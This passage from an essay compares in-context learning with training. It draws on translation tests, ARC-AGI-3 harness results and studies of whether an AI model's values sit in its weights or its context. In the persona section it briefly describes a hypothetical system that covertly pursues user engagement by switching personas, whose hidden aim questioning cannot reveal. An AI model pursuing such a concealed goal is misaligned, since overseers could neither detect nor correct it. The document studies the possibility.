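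To find out what the models were learning from, Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model with a million-token window, and combined the test sentences into one set of 100. The scores below measure how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lengths count words and punctuation marks.

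| Material in the prompt | Length | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

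Giving Gemini the whole book raised its translation score by 23 points into Kalamang and 22 into English. Translating word by word with a dictionary scored about 18 in both directions, so Gemini did more than substitute words. But the explanations, which make up four-fifths of the book, added nothing to the examples when Gemini translated into English, and less than four points when it translated into Kalamang.

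Aycock and colleagues attribute even those few points to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose linearly with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and no prompt departed significantly from that line. The explanations could therefore help by themselves because they mention many Kalamang words in passing. A prompt with a few examples chosen to match the words in each test sentence averaged 800 words and scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, better than the whole book.

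So Gemini relied more on the book's example sentences than on its explanations of grammar. Grammar did help a little when the researchers kept the examples but replaced the explanations with a list of the language's general features, such as its word order. With this prompt, Gemini was up to 3% better than with the examples alone at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. At labelling the meaning of each part of a word, it scored 46.1%, compared with 45.4% for the examples alone and 40.1% for the whole book. The labelling test had only 447 words, so the 0.7-point gain over the examples alone is too small to mean much.

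Aycock and colleagues see a possible difference from people, who tend to learn problem-solving better from worked examples with explanations than by discovery. That comparison suits an adult in a language class. Children learn their first language without anyone explaining its grammar, and Gemini was closer to them in this respect. But children have to discover the grammar, and Gemini's score depends so closely on vocabulary that it is weak evidence that Gemini discovered it too. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and stronger models may make better use of the explanations.

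### Games without instructions

A grammar book gives the learner the rules, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, the learner has to find them by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, gives players no instructions, so they have to work out what each action does, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The rules of an unpublished game can't be in a model's weights, although a company could train a model on many similar games. The model would then have learned how to explore such games, much as Harlow's monkeys learned how to approach each new pair of objects.

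Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so they measure how quickly the model learns as well as whether it wins. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

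Both results come from the same weights but different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what goes into its context. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own tools. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacts the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

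| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. With no reasoning effort, it raised the score by 61 points, from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the Provider Adapter handled the rest of the history.

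An earlier experiment by OpenAI shows that losing context between actions can hurt a model's performance. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and left only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

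Better management of the context doesn't explain all the progress. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly treats this as the fair comparison between the two. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, about 55 came with the new model and 37 with the new harness. The harness's share might have been larger or smaller if ARC Prize had first put the older model in the Provider Adapter. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. That result is weaker evidence of what the model learned, because a harness can include tools that do part of the work.

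The harness results count in favour of in-context learning. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, and it played far better when it could keep more of what it had worked out. With the Standard harness, it was a little like H.M. with a notebook.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness also show what it learned. In one game it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the positions of the controls that changed them, and used it to write plans several steps long. In another set-up, where Astra could write and run programs, it began a maze game by writing one to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against the game. Its later tools built on earlier ones, a small case of accumulation, but ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together.

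ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but the strongest models did not. People collectively can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48%.

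These games are small, however. The human testers tried about nine in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize notes that, unlike most of the real world, the games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way. Astra's result is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn something unfamiliar from its own experience as efficiently as people do, though the skill it learned was one that people can pick up in minutes.

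### A million tokens and ten years

Childhood is much longer than a context window. Suppose a child hears 15,000 words a day. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, so the child would hear enough to fill it in 50 days. By age ten, the child would have heard about 55 million words, enough to fill 73 such windows. This count leaves out everything the child saw, touched and did, which Amitay came to regard as a serious omission from the argument about data.

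On the other hand, the Kalamang book contains about as many words as this child would hear in a week, and no child could translate a language after a week. Gemini could translate Kalamang with the book, though badly, because it already knew English and had read a great deal about other languages. An adult linguist would be a better comparison. Much of what looks like fast learning in a context is the use of earlier learning in the weights. Adults also rely on earlier learning when they start a new task, and they did most of that learning during their own lives.

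Children also choose much of their experience. They drop things to see what happens and ask what words mean. A model with a grammar book can't do this, because the text doesn't respond to what it does. Astra could choose its experience in ARC-AGI-3, and it explored well. Active exploration therefore no longer clearly distinguishes learning in a context from learning in childhood, at least in a simple world that responds at once.

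A larger difference is that people accumulate skills over years. A person who plays nine games in a session can use what they learned in the first game in the ninth. Under the Standard harness, a model's notes last for only one game, so the scores don't measure whether it gets better at learning games in general. A child's skills build on each other for much longer than a session. Counting becomes easy enough to use in arithmetic, which later becomes easy enough to use in algebra.

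Learning a skill in childhood depends partly on the brain consolidating recent experience, often during sleep. The closest equivalent in a context window is compaction, which also keeps the main points and discards detail, and which clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. But compaction produces a summary for the same network to read, whereas consolidation changes the system that does the reading, so a child can read a word without sounding out the letters.

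### Byrnes on textbooks, Amodei on days of learning

Steven Byrnes thinks this difference limits what any context can teach. In his thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training the model, they put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it questions that go beyond the textbooks. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it spent writing out its reasoning.

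His reason is that linear algebra consists of dozens of concepts that depend on each other. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying by one turns a list of numbers into another list. An eigenvector is a list that the multiplication only stretches or shrinks, so someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication can't understand what an eigenvector is. A typical sentence in the textbook connects one unfamiliar idea to another. A human student gets through it in weeks or months because her synapses change as she studies, and she comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her in the first week. The model's weights stay the same, so each time it produces a token it has only one pass through its layers to make sense of the book.

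The model stores keys and values so that it doesn't have to process the whole textbook again for every token. Those for page 1 depend only on page 1, so they stay the same after the model has read page 300. A student who returns to page 1 after reading the rest of the book will understand it better. A model can reread page 1 in this way only if its text enters the context again after the rest of the book.

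Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a network with $L$ layers can carry out at most $L$ steps in sequence. One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so $n$ tokens allow up to

$$n \times L$$

steps. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is a million. The model could write an explanation of matrices that suits it, and later passes could read the explanation and build on it. The reader agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach later ones to write such explanations.

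Byrnes answered that the model's own notes only add more text to the textbook. If no text could explain eigenvectors to the model in one pass, adding text won't help. Also, only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, and it carries at most about 17 bits.

Astra's shorthand is evidence against the strongest form of this argument. The model had to invent symbols for an unfamiliar game and then used them over many separate passes, so a model can understand notes from earlier passes about something absent from its weights. But the ideas in those notes were simple and built from familiar ones such as length, position and rotation. Astra also did much better when it could keep more than its chosen notes, so the notes evidently left out something useful. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, as he acknowledges, and learning a game in ten minutes is a poor substitute for learning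 linear algebra.

Dario Amodei is more optimistic. In the interview with Patel, he compared in-context learning to learning on the job, though a little weaker and more short-term, and said that a million tokens "can be days of human learning". That estimate is about right for reading. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or just over six working days.

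Amodei's main example was software. An engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said few customers complain that Claude lacks a long-standing employee's familiarity with their code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a worker needs to know. His example was a video editor who spends six months learning what Patel and his audience like. Patel had tried to use models for similar jobs, such as picking clips from a transcript, and found them fairly good at first but hard to improve through feedback.

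Byrnes uses the same example as Amodei to reach the opposite conclusion. He thinks models are most likely to fail on a company's private code when it has many interconnected oddities that appear nowhere on the internet. Neither offers a measurement. Amodei has better access to customers' reports than almost anyone, but he also has a financial interest in the models.

Even if Amodei is right, a context of a million tokens is equivalent to a week at work, far less than a childhood. He expects longer contexts to close some of the gap, and considers lengthening them a problem of engineering rather than research. At that rate, six months would take 26 million tokens. In Llama-3-70B, the keys and values for that many tokens would take up about 8.5 terabytes, some 60 times the size of the weights. Patel objected that people already see models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei replied that developers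 may train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. He also said that Anthropic was working on models that keep learning on the job, with a good chance of success within a year or two, but he thought that most of the economic value would come without such learning.

### The same material in the context and in the weights

One way to test Byrnes's claim is to compare putting material in a model's context with training the model on the same material. Aycock and colleagues did this with the roughly 1,200 example sentences from the Kalamang book. Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower after fine-tuning on the sentences than with them in its prompt. The researchers suspect that Gemini's earlier instruction tuning interfered.

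The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Translating into Kalamang, it scored 7.3 with the sentences in its prompt and 18.5 after fine-tuning, without them in the prompt. Translating into English, it scored 22.9 and 23.0 respectively. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers prompted an instruction-tuned version of Llama but fine-tuned the original. They also fine-tuned NLLB, a small model built for translation, which scored 34.2 into Kalamang, compared with 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its context. Into English, NLLB scored 28.6 and Gemini scored 33.1.

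Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee better learning. If understanding had to be in the weights, fine-tuning Gemini should have worked better than prompting it. But a short round of fine-tuning on isolated sentences is very different from a student's months of work, and Kalamang sentences test vocabulary more than an understanding of concepts that depend on one another.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (preprint, July 2026) covers a longer sequence of learning, comparing eight ways of updating the same small model, Qwen3-8B, as its tasks change. Two improve a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. GEPA tries out changes to the model's instructions and keeps the best, while ACE maintains a list of advice and edits it after each round. Four change the weights by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The last two try to compress what is in the context, one with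 the method from *Cartridges*.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then to answer questions about biology. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be its scores on the first two tasks just after learning each one, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ its scores on them at the end. The average change is

$$\frac{(b_1 - a_1) + (b_2 - a_2)}{2}$$

If a model scored 60% on tools and 70% on finance just after learning them, and 40% on both at the end, its average change would be −25 points. A negative change means the model forgot some of what it had learned.

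GEPA learned finance quickly, improving the score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, a form of fine-tuning that pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions, was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The two compression methods forgot less than the prompts but learned little.

The second experiment used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn changed facts without losing unchanged ones. GEPA did best on the changed facts, though its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT had protected old skills, but its score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, handled the changes best overall but did badly on a third task, predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback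 was noisy.

Models did improve with experience in a test closer to office work, where they had to carry out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With ACE's list of advice, a larger Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step sequences, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the small model's completion rate from zero to 40%. Both fell close to zero on sequences of ten steps.

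The preprint concludes that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change, but this is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems. GEPA forgot finance because its optimiser rewrote the instructions to suit biology and had no reward for keeping the earlier advice. A long context could have kept the finance examples. The researchers note that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. The results still count against the idea that a short set of notes can stand in for years of experience, unless something protects the old notes while the model writes new ones.

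A more direct test of the dispute would vary how many new concepts depend on each other. Researchers could invent a branch of mathematics and write textbooks in which the last idea depends on two, five or twenty earlier ones. They would give one copy of a model the textbook in its context, with room to write notes, and train another on the textbook and exercises. Human students would study the same book for several weeks. Byrnes's argument implies that the copy with the textbook in its context would manage the short chains and fail on the long ones, however long its notes were. If it did as well as the students on the long chains too, Amodei's comparison with days or weeks of human learning would apply to understanding as well as to reading.

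## What it means for values to lie in the weights or form in the context

A player in ARC-AGI-3 either completes a level or doesn't, so ARC Prize could measure learning with a score. Values are harder to measure, partly because people use the word for different things. Suppose that a model answers messages for an online shop, and a customer has paid too much without noticing. "The model values honesty" could mean any of the following:

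- The model says it would tell the customer, or chooses to tell them in a test. This is an expressed value.
- Honesty governs what the model does when it handles the real customer's money, whether or not it ever mentions honesty. This is an operative value.
- The model will be honest if the shop's instructions ask for honesty. This is a disposition to adopt a value when given certain input.
- The model will be honest whatever the instructions say. This is a value held across inputs.

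### Two models, two contexts and one choice

Two hypothetical models, A and B, work for this shop under two sets of instructions, one stressing fairness to customers and the other stressing revenue. The table shows how often each model tells the customer about the mistake.

| | Fairness instructions | Revenue instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 90% |
| **Model B** | 95% | 10% |

Models A and B behave the same way when the shop's instructions prioritize fairness. When the instructions prioritize revenue, A is still honest, while B adopts whatever priority the shop gives it.

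Once training has set the weights $\theta$, a model is a function that turns a context $c$ into probabilities for what it might do next:

$$p(\text{behaviour}) = f_\theta(c)$$

B's 10% rate of honesty comes from its weights and the revenue instructions together. Asking which of the two contains the value is like asking whether a rectangle gets its area from its length or its width. But researchers can measure how much behaviour changes when they vary one and hold the other fixed. Averaged over the two contexts, replacing A with B lowers the rate of honesty by 40 percentage points. Averaged over the two models, replacing the fairness instructions with the revenue instructions lowers it by 45, but the drop is only 5 points for A and 85 for B.

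The answer also depends on which contexts the researchers try, just as estimates of heritability depend on which environments geneticists study. Genes account for more of the variation in height where everyone eats well than where some people go hungry. Similarly, if every shop in the test asked for fairness, the context would seem to make no difference to B.

B may value fairness in one shop and revenue in the other, or it may have one constant value, obedience to whoever writes its instructions, which lies in its weights. To choose between these descriptions, researchers would need to test B in more contexts, such as one in which the customer gives the instructions.

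A child is like B in that it is ready to adopt the norms of whichever society it grows up in. But people who move abroad as adults usually keep many of the norms they grew up with, whereas B's norms change as soon as its instructions do. People carry the effects of experience into later situations, while the shop's instructions leave B's weights unchanged.

### What could take the place of a reward system

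Humans start with unlearned likes and dislikes, such as liking sweet tastes and disliking pain. Experience builds new wants on these, partly because dopamine makes rewarded actions more likely. A girl who enjoys her father's praise may practise the piano to get it, and years later want to play when nobody is listening.

While processing a prompt, a standard transformer has no separate system that marks some of the input as good. It processes praise with the same attention mechanism and weights as any other text, such as a bus timetable.

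A model can learn about wants from its context. After reading half the diary of a woman who is falling in love with sailing, a model will predict that she buys a boat. It has learned what she wants, but this gives no reason to think that the model wants a boat too. A model's use of the first person is also weak evidence that it has the wants it describes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar. Its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", although Claude has neither.

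The difference between predicting and wanting shrinks when a model can act. If software carries out whatever the model predicts a determined sailor would do next, it will buy the boat. If the predictions are good enough, it will even find another seller when the first one backs out. For someone worried about what an AI system will do, it may not matter much whether anything in the network wants the boat. It still matters what produced the behavior, because behavior that depends on the diary should stop when the diary leaves the context.

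In-context reinforcement learning comes closest to a reward system that works within a context. In a method from 2016 called RL-squared, a trained network receives each reward as part of its input and learns new tasks with its weights fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick's simulated network learned this way which of two options gave more reward. Its preference for, say, the left option came entirely from the context, and it would switch if that option stopped giving reward. Its pursuit of reward came from the weights, which training had adjusted to maximize total reward.

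This arrangement fits the context-as-lifetime view rather well. The fixed pursuit of reward corresponds to an innate reward system, and the preference for left corresponds to something learned in life. But the learned preference is only a means to an end that training had already set, whereas the girl at the piano now wants to play even without praise.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models can learn from rewards in this way. A model attempted a task repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt, and its answers improved. So language models can use rewards in their context, but it is less clear whether they come to want anything new, because a model trained to be helpful may treat a score only as information about what the user is asking for.

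Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for generous choices in one game, then removing the scores and giving it a different game in which generosity leaves the player worse off. A second copy of the model would play the new game after reading the same record of the first, labelled as a stranger's play. If both copies became equally generous, the record would have worked as an example to imitate. If only the first copy did, and it stayed generous without scores, the case that it had learned a new want would be much stronger.

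### Characters learned in training

Other accounts say that the values in a model's output belong to characters. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to a person with goals and to a rock with none, and which of them exists depends on the starting conditions. Likewise, the same weights can produce speech from characters with opposite values, depending on the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues proposed the related metaphor of role play in 2023. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as a model always choosing a character to play based on its context.

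Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed these ideas into the persona selection model. A persona is a character with stable traits and values. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many personas, because predicting a story requires working out what the people in it want. In one example, a model that had only been pretrained continued a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the continuation, David wrote her a lukewarm reference. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

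On this account, training and context do similar work. Before developers relied on post-training, they could get a passable assistant by starting the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful. Either method makes some characters more probable than others. In Bayesian terms,

$$p(\text{character} \mid \text{context}) \propto p(\text{context} \mid \text{character})\; p(\text{character})$$

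where the last factor depends on training. Suppose that training leaves a 99% probability of an honest assistant and a 1% probability of a deceitful one, and that a conversation contains a line 50 times as likely to come from the deceitful one. The probability of the deceitful character rises to about 34%. A second, independent line of the same kind raises it to 96%.

Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all post-training as a change in such probabilities, but they cite good evidence that context and training act on the same parts of a network. In one experiment, researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the context and further training all shifted the model along these directions. Another experiment found that a direction associated with the Assistant existed before post-training,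 when it corresponded to helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that structures carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A context may only select a character that is already in the weights, much as a chemical selects which body plan a water flea develops. This possibility is a serious problem for the idea that values form in a context as they do over a human life.

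A supporter of the context-as-lifetime view can answer that characters need not come from a finite list. A prompt might describe a retired judge who forgives every crime except littering, and a capable model could write her decisions although no such judge appears in its training text. The regression networks in Garg and colleagues' experiments inferred coefficients that were not in their training data, and some language models assembled invented words from parts in their prompts. When the possibilities are continuous, choosing one amounts to building it. People also build their characters partly from inherited emotions such as fear and affection.

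This answer is convincing for new combinations of familiar traits. It explains less well how a context could produce a concern unlike anything in the training text, and even if it is right, the judge doesn't last beyond the conversation.

There is also evidence that some values in the weights are not confined to one character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, one of the tasks Claude most prefers, and on tails it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%.

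Post-training had therefore put a preference into the weights that influenced even text in which the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues list several possible reasons. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, the network may predict events that turn out as the Assistant would want, or the network itself may have preferences. They do not think the evidence settles which is right.

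They also describe how a system could pursue something that none of its characters wants. Suppose that post-training rewards keeping users engaged, and the network learns to change persona whenever a user seems bored. Each persona might be sincere and have no interest in engagement. Engagement would still be an operative value of the whole system, but asking the personas about their values would not reveal it.

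### Value questionnaires in different conversations

Kovač and colleagues tested how much an irrelevant conversation changes the values models express. They had each of 21 models chat with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess. Each model then answered a standard psychological questionnaire that measures ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power.

For models without an assigned role, the researchers checked whether the order of the ten values stayed the same from topic to topic. A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.84, but several others scored below 0.5.

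The researchers also had the models play characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's books and checked whether, for instance, the characters who cared most about benevolence after one conversation still did after another. Mixtral was again the most stable, with a stability of only about 0.43. Two studies of people found higher stability over years (0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28) than the models showed after only a change of topic.

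When the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's figure for the characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, but the order of values within each character stayed about as stable as before. The characters were drifting towards the same set of values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, where an instruction to show more or less benevolence gradually lost its effect over 100 turns. Both results suggest that the weights contain a default character, and that a model returns to it as the opening instruction becomes a smaller part of the context. They don't show what would happen if the whole conversation kept supporting the new character, which would be more like growing up.

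### Coherent preferences and the contexts that change them

Questionnaires written for people can give unreliable results with models, whose answers may depend on the language of the question or the order of the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They drew the outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and presented each pair in both orders.

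They then looked for utilities, numbers that would account for all the choices together. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, their formula divides the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

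Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of GPT-4o and a smaller version were stable across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated software code. But when they told a model that it was a particular American politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can produce two almost unrelated sets of preferences. Unrelated code gives a model no reason to choose differently,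 so stability in that test is weak evidence that the model holds the same values across inputs.

Telling a model to be Donald Trump openly asks it for someone else's values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tests a less obvious change, in a setup like the shop example with five models and five contexts. The models made choices, such as which of two countries had the more interesting culture, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

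Trhlik and colleagues compared five models' choices between every pair of contexts, on six questions about countries. The differences were statistically significant in 37% of 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B least, with 15. All five models favoured the Global South more in video scripts than on average, and the Global North more when the question had no stated purpose.

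In a separate test with 50 outcomes, models kept the same broad order of priorities when the context changed, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that valued one life in some region as much as two elsewhere might value it as much as five in another context.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such preferences belong to the combination of a model and its context. The evidence for this is good for expressed values. However, a user will read a video script aloud, so the model may be predicting what a presenter would say. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that later and larger Qwen models have more tightly clustered value profiles than earlier and smaller ones. This need not conflict with Claude's large changes between tasks, since a stronger model could have a more definite default character and also be better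 at writing for a particular audience.

### Preferences that don't motivate

Coherent preferences might still have little influence outside the test that reveals them. Mazeika and colleagues found some influence on answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a stated choice with no consequences for the model.

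Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was on offer.

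The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because text written after an appeal to make a special effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. Text written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

The models' preferences were therefore expressed values that did not affect how well they wrote. They may still affect other behavior. A conscientious translator would do equally good work for two charities while preferring one of them, and post-training may have made the models conscientious in the same way. But to work as a reward in a context, as praise does for a child, a promised outcome has to change what the model does, and these promises did not.

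Promises of harmful outcomes did affect the models' writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals from the results. Texts written for these causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause. An aversion that post-training had probably strengthened affected the models' work, while their rankings of countries and religions did not. A model's account of its own values would be poor evidence of this difference. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and GPT-4o kept stating the same widely shared values through more than 100 rounds, although a blind judge could not tell its successive changes apart.

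## How far a context can change the values a model expresses

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that post-training can give a model aversions that affect its work. It is less clear whether text in the context can do the same. Researchers have tried to install values in models without post-training and to override the values of post-trained models, and have tested whether those values erode over a long conversation.

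When a context changes a model's answers, the model's values may have changed or it may be playing a part. An actor who plays a miser may still be generous offstage. A change of values should affect what the model does as well as what it says, extend to subjects the context never mentioned, and persist when the context no longer calls for it.

### Installing an assistant with three examples

A base model is a language model that has had pretraining but no post-training. If someone asks it a question, it may repeat the question or add further questions, because many documents continue that way. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn base models into assistants with a 671-word prompt. It began by describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gave three requests with replies. In one, the user asked for the best way to torture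 a friend who had stolen money, and the assistant comforted the user, explained the ethical problem and suggested constructive alternatives.

The researchers tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, 200 of which were written to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on safety and five other qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity. When people compared pairs of replies, they agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

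| Model | Set-up | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | Request only | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| | Prompt with three examples | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| | Post-trained version | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| **Llama-2-70B** | Request only | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| | Prompt with three examples | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| | Post-trained version | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| **Mistral-7B** | Prompt with three examples | 4.92 | 4.63 |
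| | Post-trained version | 4.75 | 4.44 |

Safety is the quality closest to a value. In the largest model, the prompt raised it almost to the level that post-training achieved. Plain examples without the description or the careful style raised Llama-2-7B's safety score only to 1.97.

Lin and colleagues also studied what post-training changes by checking how highly the base model ranked each token in replies from post-trained models. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Most of the others were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to warnings and refusals. The researchers conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model to talk like an assistant.

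These percentages are weaker evidence about values than they seem, because the base model ranked each token after reading the post-trained model's reply up to that point. If a reply already begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", any competent model will finish the refusal. Whether the user gets help depends on those first few words, so a small share of the tokens can make a large difference to the model's behavior.

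The prompt is only 671 words long, which also counts against a strong reading. Nobody could teach a child honesty and care for others in so few words. The model must already have been able to write as an honest, caring character, and the prompt made it do so.

### Where prompting falls short of post-training

Later work found a larger gap. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the same prompt to more base models and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of requests with follow-ups where answers are graded out of ten. With the prompt, the base version of Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40, compared with 8.74 for its post-trained version. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50, compared with 8.99 for its post-trained version.

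The prompted GPT-4 base model fell behind the post-trained model mostly on follow-up requests. It scored 7.96 on first requests and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the post-trained model scored about 9 on both. All three examples in the prompt were single exchanges. When the researchers added examples with follow-ups, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second requests rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below its post-trained version. Adding single exchanges stopped helping after about 10 to 30 examples.

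Some of the original success came from how Lin and colleagues' software chose tokens, not from the context. It always picked the most probable token and discouraged repetition. With these settings, one version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first requests without any examples and 7.00 with them.

Zhao and colleagues also found that including the description of a good assistant made no significant difference, so at least for following instructions, the models relied more on examples of an assistant behaving well than on the description. It also mattered that each reply matched its request. In a prompt with six examples, moving each reply to the next request reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. This differs from Min and colleagues' result for classification, where random labels did little harm.

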